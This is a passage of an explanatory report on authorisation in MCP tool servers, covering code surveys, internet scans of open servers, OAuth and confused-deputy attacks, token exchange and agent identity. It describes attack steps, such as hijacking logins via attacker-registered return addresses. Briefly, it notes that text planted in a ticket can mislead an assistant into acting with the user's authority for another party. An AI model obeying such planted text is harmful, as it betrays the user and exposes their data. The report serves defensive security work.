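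Huang and colleagues attribute the fault to the model's place between the user and the server. Language models often run as outside services that keep no memory between requests, and a server can't trust them to pass on a user's identity. Developers therefore have the user log in directly to the server and save the result, which also avoids repeated logins. This explanation fits many local servers well but is less convincing for servers on HTTP, since the client can send Ana's token in a header that the model never handles.

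### What the study of 6,137 servers did

To find out how common the fault is, Huang and colleagues built an analysis program, MCPAuthChecker, and ran it on 6,137 open-source servers from two existing research collections. Of these, 2,421 are written in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. About two thirds are developer tools. Most have attracted little attention, and 5,246 have 50 or fewer GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like.

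The program first has to find where each tool begins. This is hard because developers register tools in many ways, and some servers build their list of tools only when they run. The program then follows the possible paths through the code from the tool to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, changing a file or contacting an outside service. It looks for an authorisation check along each path and records when the check happens and whether it depends on the caller.

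Reading the code doesn't always show whether one caller can use another's permission. A code path may check a saved flag without showing whose login set it, which becomes clear only when the server runs. In such cases the program starts the server on the researchers' own machine, sends it tool calls through a proxy and watches the results. If a sensitive operation goes ahead without a prompt or a refusal, the program concludes that the saved authorisation was enough.

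Huang and colleagues judged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, to be insecure. Their detailed results sort only 5,400 servers into secure and insecure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Among the servers that they did sort, the insecure share is 52.7%. The shares by category below use that smaller total:

| Category | Judged insecure | No check at all |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics and monitoring | 62.2% | 18.9% |
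| Security and testing | 59.7% | 26.9% |
| Web scraping and search | 55.0% | 29.4% |
| Data science and AI | 54.9% | 24.1% |
| API and integration | 54.7% | 18.3% |
| Productivity and collaboration | 53.4% | 17.6% |
| Developer tools | 52.0% | 25.1% |
| Databases and storage | 46.9% | 9.2% |
| Cloud and infrastructure | 45.7% | 14.3% |

Few database servers lack a check altogether, but nearly half still fail, mostly because their checks are partial. The analytics and cloud figures are less certain because those categories are smaller, with about 90 and 70 servers respectively.

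Among servers with up to 50 stars, 51.9% were insecure, compared with 65.2% of those with more than 1,000. The second group has only 66 servers, so the difference doesn't show that popular servers are worse, but it gives no support to the idea that they have safer authorisation. Huang and colleagues also report that insecure servers cluster among a few prolific developers. The three developers with the most servers also had the most insecure ones, but only about a third of their servers were insecure, which is below the overall rate. The clustering therefore mainly reflects how many servers they publish.

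Adding up the categories gives 1,279 servers with no check, 242 that check once and reuse the result, and 1,639 with partial checks or checks that depend on data in the server's memory. Some servers appear in more than one group. The pure form of Ana's case, a single saved login, is therefore the rarest. The larger groups also contain other cases. For example, if a server has no check and holds nobody's credential, Ben may gain access that was never meant for him without using anyone else's permission.

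### How far the figures can be trusted

The study's threat model assumes that a legitimate user has already authorised the server and that the attacker can send tool calls to the server. The attacker doesn't control the server or hold any of its credentials.

The 46.4% figure from Huang and colleagues is the share of published server code that fails to separate callers. The share that an outsider could exploit today may be much smaller, because an attacker must be able to reach the server. Ben can't send calls to a stdio server from another computer unless somebody has connected it to a network. Huang and colleagues analysed both stdio and HTTP servers, using a proxy that gave them the same interface for testing, but didn't examine live deployments. The exploitable share can also change with how people run the servers. A tool that is harmless on Ana's laptop becomes dangerous when a colleague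 puts the same code on a shared machine.

The live tests also have a weakness. Huang and colleagues describe checking whether a call succeeds under the existing authorisation, but they don't describe making that call as a second user. A server that correctly remembers Ana would let her next call through without a prompt, so a test that doesn't change the caller can't distinguish it from a server that would also let Ben through. The tests may also miss vulnerable servers, because the researchers used no real users' credentials. If an outside service rejected a call for lack of a valid key, the refusal could look like a working authorisation check.

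The researchers measured their program's accuracy on 100 randomly chosen projects, 50 in Python and 50 in other languages. It found 92.3% of the authorisation logic in the Python projects and 90.1% in the others, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. A missed check makes a server look less secure than it is, and a false positive makes it look more secure. If these rates applied to whole servers, the two errors would partly cancel, and the number of insecure servers would fall from 2,846 to roughly 2,730. That wouldn't alter the main finding. But these rates cover only the detection of authorisation, and the paper reports none for the harder judgement of whether the authorisation belongs to the right caller.

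The disclosures provide stronger evidence on a smaller scale. Huang and colleagues examined 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each and found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Developers of two projects replied that others had already reported similar problems, which had entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A third project had fixed the fault in its latest release. The other five were still going through disclosure, and one of their maintainers had confirmed the fault and promised a fix. The eight projects make up about 9% of the sample, far below the insecure share in the large survey, but this figure counts only severe faults that the researchers considered worth reporting individually. Because the full survey found so many affected servers, they chose to notify maintainers in stages.

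### Is the specification at fault?

Huang and colleagues hold that caller identity confusion is a fault of implementations, not of the MCP specification. They have good grounds, because the specification advised developers to bind each session to a user, and the C# and Go SDKs show that this was possible.

Other parts of their paper weaken the claim. They say one reason a server ran commands for any caller is that MCP doesn't require servers to authenticate callers or bind their identity. They also acknowledge that the protocol doesn't specify how a server should limit saved authorisation. The specification doesn't cause the fault, but a developer can make this mistake and still conform. Few of the official kits bound their sessions, which suggests that a recommendation was not enough even for the people closest to the project.

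As a fix, Huang and colleagues suggest creating a separate session for each connection during the opening handshake and checking every later call against it, but MCP removed that handshake four months after their paper appeared. Their sample code compares a saved client ID with a name the caller supplies, which would prevent accidental mix-ups but would not stop a caller who knows the right name.

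Turning the recommendation into a MUST would be awkward for state handles because, as Alexander points out, the protocol has no concept of a handle. `ord_7f3k` is sent as an ordinary string, so a general conformance test can't tell which arguments need an owner. This doesn't explain the rule for `requestState`, which is a defined field that every server uses in the same way. The maintainers already require servers to protect its integrity where tampering could do harm, and they could have required servers to include its owner in the protected contents in the same cases.

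## How many tool servers check who is calling?

Huang and colleagues' survey of 6,137 codebases covers what developers wrote, not how many running servers let strangers in. An operator may put a login in front of badly written code, or forget to turn on the login in good code. To count open servers, researchers have to find servers on the internet and send them requests. Several teams have done this since mid-2025, and the share of open servers in their results ranged from 9% to 100%, mostly because they found their servers in different ways.

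### Searching the internet for live servers

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services, for traces that MCP servers tend to leave, such as the header name `mcp-session-id`. After they filtered out ordinary websites and removed repeats of the same IP address and port, 28,715 candidates remained. A script then sent each candidate the older protocol's `initialize` message and kept the 7,973 live servers that sent back a valid MCP reply. Two researchers reviewed 100 of them by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

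Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) accepted a static token or an API key.

Probably only a minority of servers can identify an individual caller, because a shared key doesn't show which of its holders is calling. That minority consists of some of the OAuth group and the servers whose operators give each person a separate key.

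The 40.55% figure is weak evidence about servers that companies run internally, because FOFA and Shodan can miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks. The script also kept only servers that replied in valid MCP format, so it may have dropped servers that rejected unauthenticated callers with a plain refusal, which would inflate the open share. It still recognised 4,740 servers with some form of authentication. A service that runs at several addresses is also counted several times. When the researchers later cleaned a subset of 1,118 servers by hand, they discarded 387 as duplicates.

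### Testing the logins

Zhou and colleagues then examined how well the OAuth logins worked. They needed servers that they could test without arranging access with each operator, so they chose those whose login service advertised automatic registration. They narrowed the list from there:

| Step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Servers using OAuth | 2,428 |
| Keep those that advertise automatic registration | 1,118 |
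| Remove 387 duplicates | 731 |
| Remove 32 that turned out to require no authentication | 699 |
| Remove 573 that they couldn't test | 126 |
| Remove 7 that skipped the user's part of the login | 119 |

Of the 573 servers that could not be tested, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 did not offer the registration they advertised.

The researchers connected to the remaining 119 servers through an ordinary coding assistant and recorded the traffic. Their software looked for missing safeguards and sent altered requests, for example with the PKCE secret removed, to see whether the login service would still accept them. It raised 379 alerts, 54 of which the researchers dismissed after checking by hand. Every server had at least one confirmed flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 confirmed flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types of flaw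 add up to 335.

| Category | Servers affected | Most common flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic registration | 115 (96.6%) | An anonymous caller can register any return address (114 servers) |
| Clients on users' own machines | 102 (85.7%) | The login works without PKCE or with a weak form of it (81); the approval page hides the return address (72) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | 34 (28.6%) | The login service accepts a changed return address (28) |
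| Access to a further service on the user's behalf | 18 (15.1%) | The second login drops PKCE (12) |

To exploit the most common flaw, an attacker registers a client whose return address is the attacker's own website, then sends Ines a login link for it. The link leads to the genuine login service. If she logs in and approves, the service sends the one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and therefore holds the secret. The ticket server then checks every call correctly but identifies the attacker as Ines. Seven of the nine CVE entries that the researchers obtained concern this flaw. They did not take over any real accounts and tested the full attacks only in controlled environments.

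All 119 servers had a flaw, but they are a selected group, about 5% of the OAuth servers. The researchers chose them partly because they allowed open registration, which is where the most common flaw occurs, and had to leave out servers with strict access controls, which may be among the best protected. A different sample could look considerably better, though 81 logins that work without proper PKCE would be a poor result in almost any sample.

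### "No OAuth" and "no authentication"

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study by an independent security researcher, reports a higher figure: 380 of the 414 servers it security-tested, or 91.8%, had no OAuth. The tested servers were among 640 that Padilla confirmed in four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, using addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of website certificates, software package registries and MCP directories.

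A server without OAuth may still require a credential. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, 69.55% of servers had no OAuth but only 40.55% had no authentication, because the rest asked for a static token or a key. Padilla also found static tokens and keys in use, yet the study's discussion refers to the 91.8% as the rate of unauthenticated servers. Only the scan of 21 July counted servers whose tools anyone could call, and it found 106 of 464 (22.8%). The number open in practice was probably higher, since Padilla also found servers that accepted empty or predictable tokens.

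Padilla's selection method also raised the 91.8%. The scanner confirmed a server only if it completed a handshake with a caller who had no credentials, and Padilla excluded servers that returned an authentication error. MCP's OAuth rules require a server to refuse a request without a token, so servers that applied them from the first message were not tested. The 34 tested servers that did have OAuth presumably completed the handshake without a token and asked for one later.

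Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers on 24 July. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as preview copies of a website, automated test runs and developers' laptops going offline. Some of the change may come from the scanning itself, because the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464 and then fell to 296 within six days. A warning about a vulnerable server may arrive after the server has gone, and the same code may reappear at another address.

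### Two earlier figures

The best-known figure of all is 100%. In July 2025, Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, reported that the security company Knostic had found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 gave a list of their tools to a caller who had not logged in. (It is a coincidence that Zhou and colleagues also ended up with 119 servers.)

Knostic says its script ran more than 100 Shodan searches, tried a handshake with each result, and counted a candidate as an MCP server only if it answered. The script had no credentials, so servers that required a login at the start could not enter the list, and the sample was almost certain to contain only open servers. The study is good evidence that well over a thousand open servers existed at the time, but it doesn't measure how common they were. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural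 weakness in MCP*, a news article from January 2026, nonetheless repeated the number, reporting that a recent scan had found 1,862 servers without any authentication.

The figure from Astrix, another security company, is about a different kind of credential. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), Astrix researchers had a language model classify the credentials mentioned in the README files of 5,205 open-source GitHub repositories. About 88% of servers needed credentials. Some 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and the model couldn't identify the type for 26.4%.

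The 8.5% mostly describes how servers log in to the services behind them, though people often quote it as the share of servers that check their callers with OAuth. For example, a server that uses a fixed key to reach GitHub may still require each of its own users to log in, and one that uses OAuth to reach GitHub may run commands for anyone. Many of these servers run over stdio on the user's own computer, where MCP advises against the OAuth procedure. The study is better evidence about the risk of long-lived keys, since 79% of the servers that used API keys read them from environment variables. Skverer also doubts the precision of the 88%, because the model had difficulty classifying whether a server needed a credential.

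### What each percentage is a share of

Whether a server checks who is calling can depend more on its hosting platform than on its developer. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, took 179 addresses from two registries and could reach 76 of them. Smithery, a commercial platform that puts its own OAuth login in front of the servers it hosts, ran 56 of the 76. None of those 56 listed its tools to a caller who had not logged in, although three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, seven were open.

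The open share is therefore 9% across the whole sample but 35% among servers outside Smithery. Sohail notes that developers who choose Smithery may be more careful in general, so the platform may not explain the whole difference. The sample is small, and Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025.

The newest count, from 30 November 2026, comes from AllMCPs, a directory that regularly tests the servers it lists. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a post on an engineer's personal blog, reports the results. Of 8,774 hosted servers, 4,664 (53%) listed all their tools without a login, 34% enforced OAuth and 6% used API keys. Among listings that the directory marked as official or verified by their owner, 44% enforced OAuth.

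Servers in the directory also last longer than those in Padilla's scans. Of the hosted servers added in September, only 6% were offline by the end of November. People probably submit a server to a directory when they intend to keep it running, whereas a scan also picks up servers that developers left online temporarily.

| Source | Servers counted | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
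| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 found through search engines | 40.55% | No authentication |
| Padilla, all scans | 414 that accepted a stranger's handshake and could be tested | 91.8% | No OAuth |
| Padilla, 21 July | 464 that accepted a stranger's handshake | 22.8% | Tools that anyone could call |
| Goldberg | 119 from a list of servers that had answered a stranger | 100% | Tool list open to anyone |
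| Skverer | 5,205 open-source repositories | 8.5% | OAuth, mostly for reaching other services |
| Sohail, whole sample | 76 reachable servers from two registries | 9% | Tool list open to anyone |
| Sohail, outside Smithery | 20 of those 76 | 35% | Tool list open to anyone |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 hosted servers in a directory | 53% | Tool list open to anyone |

The counts by Zhou and colleagues and by Aleinikov are the most useful for estimating how many reachable servers check their callers, because both are large and include servers that refuse unknown callers. They suggest that between two fifths and a little over half of the servers outsiders can find do not check their callers at all. No comparable count exists for servers inside company networks.

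### Is the share growing?

The number of open servers has almost certainly grown. *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, by Oliveira and Fiser, reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 servers without authentication or encryption in July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later. The use of MCP also grew over that period, so the share of servers that are open may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

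Counts by different teams are hard to compare over time. Trend Micro's 492 and Knostic's 1,862 date from the same month. Cruz reported in *It's 2 AM* in December 2025 that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 open servers. Bitsight tested only likely addresses, and only three standard paths on each, so its count being well below Knostic's may not reflect a fall in the number of open servers. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report from Censys, which scans the whole internet, counted 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had begun looking for MCP only on 24 April, so much of that increase must come from its scanners finding servers that already existed.

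The share of open servers was 40.55% in the count that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026 and 53% in Aleinikov's November data, but the increase probably reflects differences between the samples. In the earlier count, 29% of servers used static tokens or keys, compared with 6% in the later one, and operators are unlikely to have abandoned keys so quickly. A more plausible explanation is that search engines also find servers set up for private use with a fixed key, which nobody would submit to a public directory. Among servers that were either open or used OAuth, 57% were open in the earlier count and about 61% in the later one, a difference too small to show a trend between two such different samples.

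Neither count yet provides much evidence about the effect of the July 2026 revision. The revision left authorisation optional, so there is no strong reason to expect a sudden change. Measuring its effect would require using the same method before and after.

### How much harm an open server can do

Most of these studies established only that a server would list its tools for anyone. Knostic and Censys chose not to run any tools. Censys points out that a server advertising `shell_exec` may be an unfinished test, or may ask for a personal token when someone tries to use the tool. Some servers are open on purpose. Cruz found several that let AI applications read a product's public documentation, which needs no more protection than the web page it came from.

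Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers they had found, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a customer-relations system that a company had meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, which is now listed as CVE-2025-61510. They don't say how many servers they checked, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common such exposure is.

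Other scans also found a mixture of harmless and serious cases. Censys found roughly 90 servers with tools whose names, such as `run_command`, suggest that they execute commands on the machine. Another server, `prod-corp-mcp-server`, contained what looked like production passwords and keys, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy for attackers. Oliveira and Fiser found at least three servers with a feature for reading patients' medical records. Padilla went further and tested live tools, which led to 68 vulnerability reports. One document search tool placed the caller's text directly into a database query, so a stranger could change what the query returned. Padilla also reports 687 tools that run shell commands, but Censys had already published the same number for a category of services in its own scan, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

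Most open servers are probably unimportant, but their operators can't rely on going unnoticed. An attacker can use software to find the servers that matter, because each server's tool list describes what it can do in a machine-readable form. SANS, a security training organisation that monitors attacks, reports that scanners are already looking for open MCP servers across the internet.

Missing authentication also occurs outside hobby projects. In research presented in 2026, Akamai, which sells internet infrastructure and security services, used an automated tool with AI support to review about 300 official MCP servers. Akamai found serious faults in three widely adopted projects, all connected with databases.

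The worst case was the server for Apache Pinot, a database for analysing large streams of data. Its HTTP mode accepted connections on every network interface of the machine and did not check who was calling. The server checked only that each query began with `SELECT`, so a stranger could read from any table. The fault, CVE-2026-49257, received 10.0 out of 10 for severity. Akamai contacted the maintainer, StarTree, on 30 September 2025, and two weeks later StarTree added OAuth, which operators have to turn on.

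Akamai's review describes the vulnerabilities it found but not how many of the 300 servers lacked authentication, so it gives no percentage to compare with the others. In one of its other two cases, the server for Apache Doris, also an analytics database, verified a token for every user but didn't check the database name argument, which let callers insert their own commands. In the other, Alibaba's server for its managed database service let anyone who could reach it search descriptions of the database's tables. Alibaba decided not to fix this, and Akamai took the case to the CERT Coordination Center, which handles the disclosure of software vulnerabilities.

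## Does the user's identity reach the system where the action happens?

A tool server usually has to log in to another system before it can act, even if it checks every caller properly. When Ines asks her assistant to close ticket 4821, the ticket server can verify from her token that the call comes from her, but it then has to get another system to change the record. The credential that the ticket server presents determines what information that system receives about Ines, and MCP leaves the choice of credential mostly to the developer.

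So far the ticket server has written straight to a database. Suppose instead that the company keeps its tickets in a separate ticket service with a web API. The ticket service accepts OAuth tokens and lets support staff close only their own team's tickets. The call now makes two hops, from the assistant to the ticket server and then to the ticket service. On the first hop, the assistant sends a token that identifies Ines and has the ticket server as its audience. Developers have three common ways to make the second hop.

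### The second hop

The simplest option is a service account. The ticket server verifies Ines's token but doesn't pass it on, and logs in to the ticket service as `mcp_app`. The ticket service checks that account's rights and records that account's name. It can't apply the team rule because the login doesn't identify Ines, so the ticket server has to apply the rule itself. The account also needs enough rights to serve everyone on the desk, including the fraud team, so one fault in the ticket server can expose every ticket.

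The ticket server could add Ines's name to its request as an ordinary field. That would improve the log, but the name would be only as reliable as the ticket server's code. Developers still have good reasons to use shared logins, because they are easy to set up and many older systems accept only a key. Skverer's survey of open-source servers found static keys far more often than OAuth.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes how one company lets staff use service accounts through a central gateway in front of dozens of MCP servers. The gateway identifies the person, checks whether that person may use the service account, and then attaches the account's credential. It records both identities. Without the check, anyone who could reach the tool could do everything the account can do. But the system behind the gateway still authorises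 the service account rather than the person, so a rule about Ines's team would have to be enforced elsewhere.

Another option is for the ticket server to forward Ines's token in its own request. The ticket service then reads her ID, applies the team rule and logs her name. This takes almost no code and seems to preserve her identity better than a service account does, but MCP forbids it.

The remaining option is for the ticket server to obtain a new token. It presents Ines's token to an authorisation server and requests another issued for the ticket service. If the authorisation server supports this fully, the new token identifies both Ines and the ticket server.

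| Design | Identity that reaches the ticket service | Rights that apply there | Name in the ticket service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | `mcp_app` | Those of `mcp_app` | `mcp_app` |
| Forwarded token | Ines, with no sign of the ticket server | Ines's | Ines |
| New token | Ines, with the ticket server acting for her | Ines's, within the token's scope | Both, if the service logs both |

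### Why MCP forbids forwarding

A forwarded token usually fails the audience check at either the ticket server or the ticket service. If Ines's token names the ticket server as its audience, the ticket service should refuse it. If it names the ticket service, the ticket server should have refused it on arrival. An authorisation server can list both in one token, which would satisfy both checks, but the Model Context Protocol bans forwarding even then.

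Companies attach controls to a token's audience. A ticket service might, for example, limit how many requests the ticket server may send per minute, or trust that server to have already validated the arguments. If clients can obtain tokens that also work directly at the ticket service, they can bypass the ticket server and its checks. Token theft also becomes more harmful. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, someone with a stolen token can extract data through a server that forwards tokens without checking them.

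Forwarding also makes the logs misleading. The ticket service's log would show a request from Ines through her assistant, although the ticket server sent it. If a bug in the ticket server changed the ticket number, nothing in that log would point to the ticket server. The ticket server's own log may also fail to distinguish one client from another, because another system issued the token, perhaps as a string that only that system can interpret.

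Separate tokens can be useful even for a server that only relays requests and seems to have nothing to check. According to the guidance, such a server may need controls later, and these are easier to add if the tokens are separate from the start. This is a reasonable argument, but the damage to security and logs is a stronger one.

MCP's ban on forwarding tokens doesn't guarantee that Ines's identity reaches the next system. The specification allows a server to act as an OAuth client to that system, but it doesn't require the separate token to identify the user. A developer who stops forwarding tokens and switches to `mcp_app` complies with MCP, but the ticket service then receives less information about Ines than before.

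Audience checks also depend on the issuer putting the right audience in the token. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, records a fault in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. FastMCP's login component ignored which server the client had asked for and issued the token for a base address set by the developer. If several servers shared that base address, each could check the audience correctly and still accept a token that the user had meant for a different one.

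### The confused deputy

In security engineering, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone manipulates into using its authority for the wrong party. Kumar and colleagues cite a 1988 article by Norman Hardy for the term. The ticket server becomes one if it uses `mcp_app` without checking the team rule. Ines is not allowed to close fraud tickets, but `mcp_app` is, so she can close one by asking the ticket server to do it.

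The MCP guidance discusses at length a less obvious version of this problem, which affects servers that connect MCP clients to a third-party service. Suppose the support desk uses an MCP server that reads files from an outside storage company. The MCP server uses the same client ID with the storage company, whichever assistant makes the request, but it lets any MCP client register automatically.

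1. Ines connects her assistant to the MCP server, logs in at the storage company and approves access. The storage company leaves a cookie in her browser recording that she has approved the MCP server's client ID.
2. An attacker registers a client with the MCP server, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends Ines a login link for that client.
3. Ines clicks the link, and the MCP server sends her browser on to the storage company under the same fixed client ID.
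4. The storage company finds the cookie and skips its approval page.
5. The MCP server sends a one-time code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now read Ines's files through the MCP server.

The storage company followed its own rules, since Ines had approved that client ID, and it could not have known that a different program was now behind the ID. The attack resembles the one that Zhou and colleagues found possible on most of the logins they tested, except that Ines may never see a page asking for her approval.

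The remedy is to get the user's consent for each client separately. The MCP server must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the storage company. If the client is not on the list, the server must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it is requesting at the storage company and the address that will receive the reply. A cookie that stores the answer must apply only to that client. The server must not set the cookie that tracks the login until the user has approved, because otherwise a crafted link could bypass the consent page.

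An attacker can still choose a convincing name and hope that Ines clicks "approve", so the return address is probably the most useful information on the page. The attack also works only if clients can register themselves. MCP deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, but proxies that still offer it remain exposed.

FastMCP has had this problem too. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) concerns servers that used Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, to identify users. Entra ID doesn't support automatic registration, so the FastMCP server acted as the authorisation provider in front of it, as in the storage example. Version 2.13.0 fixed the fault.

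### Exchanging one token for another

The new-token design relies on an OAuth extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020. The ticket server authenticates itself to the authorisation server, hands over Ines's token and names the ticket service as the target. The authorisation server checks all this and issues a new token. Decoded, it might contain:

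```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "sub": "ines",
  "scope": "tickets:write",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "ticket-mcp-server"
  }
}
```

The fields of such a token are called claims. `iss` identifies the authorisation server that issued the token, `aud` gives its audience, and `exp` gives its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. `sub`, the subject, identifies the person whose authority the token represents, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the party using that authority. The ticket service can now apply the team rule to Ines and log that the ticket server acted for her. The assistant does not appear in `act` because Ines logged in through it directly, so no token exchange took place then.

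In the exchange, the authorisation server has to check that Ines's token names the *ticket server* as its audience, because the ticket server presents the token. Kumar and colleagues report that the most common misconfiguration is to check for the target of the exchange as the audience instead. Skipping the check altogether would be dangerous, since any server that obtained a token could exchange it for access elsewhere.

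The claim can also describe a longer chain. Suppose Ines asks her assistant to make sure that the customer's refund goes out, and the assistant passes the job to a second agent that handles refunds. The assistant exchanges Ines's token for one that the refunds agent will accept. The refunds agent exchanges that for a token for the payments service:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
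  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "sub": "ines",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refunds-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the party making the current request, and each nested `act` identifies an earlier party. Under RFC 8693, the payments service should base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. The nested entries are informational.

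The signature on the token proves that the company's login service wrote these claims and that nobody has altered them since. If the login service did its job, it had received a valid token for Ines and had authenticated the refunds agent. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a complete and cryptographically bound trail of delegation, but that is true only if every party in the chain performs an exchange. If the assistant had called the refunds agent with a service account, the subject would be the service account, and nothing in the token would show that Ines was missing. The agents don't sign their own entries, so the history is only as trustworthy as the login service. RFC 8693 also permits an exchange that leaves out the actor, in which case the payments service receives a token that looks as if Ines were calling directly.

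The chain doesn't prove that Ines wanted this refund. She may have asked to refund a different customer and the model may have picked the wrong one, or a customer may have planted text in a ticket that misled the assistant. The token would be identical in all of these cases. In the last one, the assistant is a confused deputy, using Ines's authority on behalf of the customer who wrote the text. If the token is a bearer token, it also doesn't prove that the refunds agent presented it.

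Token exchange works best inside one company. If an outside firm runs the payments service with its own authorisation server, that firm has no reason to accept a token from the company's login service unless the two have arranged it. Otherwise Ines has to log in and give consent a second time, as in the storage example. Even inside a company, Kumar and colleagues found the standards mature but the organisational work hard. Their identity team had to switch on token exchange, which it had never needed before, and every server team had to agree to stop building its own login.

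### Does an agent need its own identity?

MCP does not specify whether the name `support-assistant` in the second token refers to a product or a single run of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the question in February 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which uses commercial products to build example solutions to security problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project and invites comments.

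Booth and colleagues' concept paper consists mostly of questions. They ask what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. They also ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, so that a person's approval can be traced to the action that followed. Their aims are more definite. They propose that access systems should be able to tell agents from people, and that logs should link an agent's actions to both the agent and the user who delegated them. The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

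The paper drew over 600 formal responses, as Galluzzo reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The centre has since released a summary of them, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the project page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI"). Two of the paper's four authors, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, also drew on the comments for NIST's *Back to the Future*, which takes a firmer view. They want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them, and report that companies and identity vendors agree. Their main objection to lending an agent a person's credentials is that nobody can then hold the right party accountable. This is especially serious in finance and health care, where the parties must not be able to deny a transaction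 afterwards.

Responses to a separate NIST request about securing AI agents took a similar position. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among those asking for agents to have unique, verifiable credentials. Okta sells identity management, so it has a commercial interest in this. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked NIST for a clear distinction between what a human intended and what an agent did, which a single shared identity can't provide.

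The respondents disagree more about whether existing tools are enough. Fisher and Galluzzo think that OAuth and similar standards can already handle many uses of agents. Aegis Labs (2026) told the centre that agents are a third kind of actor, neither human nor service account, and need their own authorisation model. The `act` claim supports NIST's side on the narrow question of naming both parties, since it has existed since 2020 and needs no new category, but it doesn't help decide what the agent should be allowed to do. Kumar and colleagues let an agent inherit its user's role and never exceed it, which still lets a misled assistant do everything Ines can. A payments service that receives a separate agent identity can be stricter, for instance by letting Ines issue refunds of any size herself but refusing large ones when an agent is acting for her.

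An identity for the application is enough for a rule like that. Giving each run its own identity takes more work, because somebody has to issue and expire many credentials, but it lets a company stop one misbehaving run without cutting off the product's other users. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that many agents exist only briefly and that their credentials should expire accordingly. They mention SPIFFE, a framework that gives cryptographic identities to running programs, as something to build on.

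The case for distinguishing an agent from its user is strong, but a separate identity for each run is worthwhile mainly where runs carry different levels of authority. Neither helps much when the agent runs on Ines's laptop under her own account, because it can use her files and stored logins, and other systems can't distinguish it from her. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend confining such agents, for example in a container that limits what they can reach. They expect consumer services to have even more difficulty, because those services don't control their customers' agents and may be unable to recognise one that holds a customer's password.

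### When no user is present

Some agents run on a schedule or respond to events, with no user logged in. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an Office 365 server that handles mail and calendars. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise unread mail, the call must run as that employee and reach only that mailbox. A nightly job that compiles the team's calendar runs without a logged-in employee, under its own service account.

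Both kinds of caller use the same server, so the token has to identify which kind is calling. Automated callers can use OAuth's client credentials grant, in which an application logs in with its own secret or key and receives a token for itself. A token for a nightly job at Ines's company might have the subject `nightly-ticket-report` and the scope `tickets:read`, with no `act` claim, because the job doesn't act on anyone's behalf. Kumar and colleagues treat the difference as a security boundary. Their gateway never lets an automated caller obtain a user's token, so a badly configured job can't start reading somebody's mail.

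However, their method for logging in such callers is dated. The service accounts send a username and password directly, under an OAuth grant dropped from OAuth 2.1, the version that MCP authorisation servers are supposed to follow. Other companies copying the design would do better to use the client credentials grant.

Jobs that a person sets up and leaves running are a harder case. Suppose Ines schedules an agent to close stale tickets every night. If it keeps a long-lived credential from her login, the ticket service applies her rights correctly, but its log shows Ines closing tickets at three in the morning, and the job stops when the company closes her account. If it runs under its own identity, it keeps running after she leaves, possibly with nobody responsible for it. A sensible compromise is to give the job its own identity with narrow rights and record a named owner, who can change.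 That record has to be kept outside the token, since Ines is neither the token's subject nor the one acting.

### Binding credentials to their issuer

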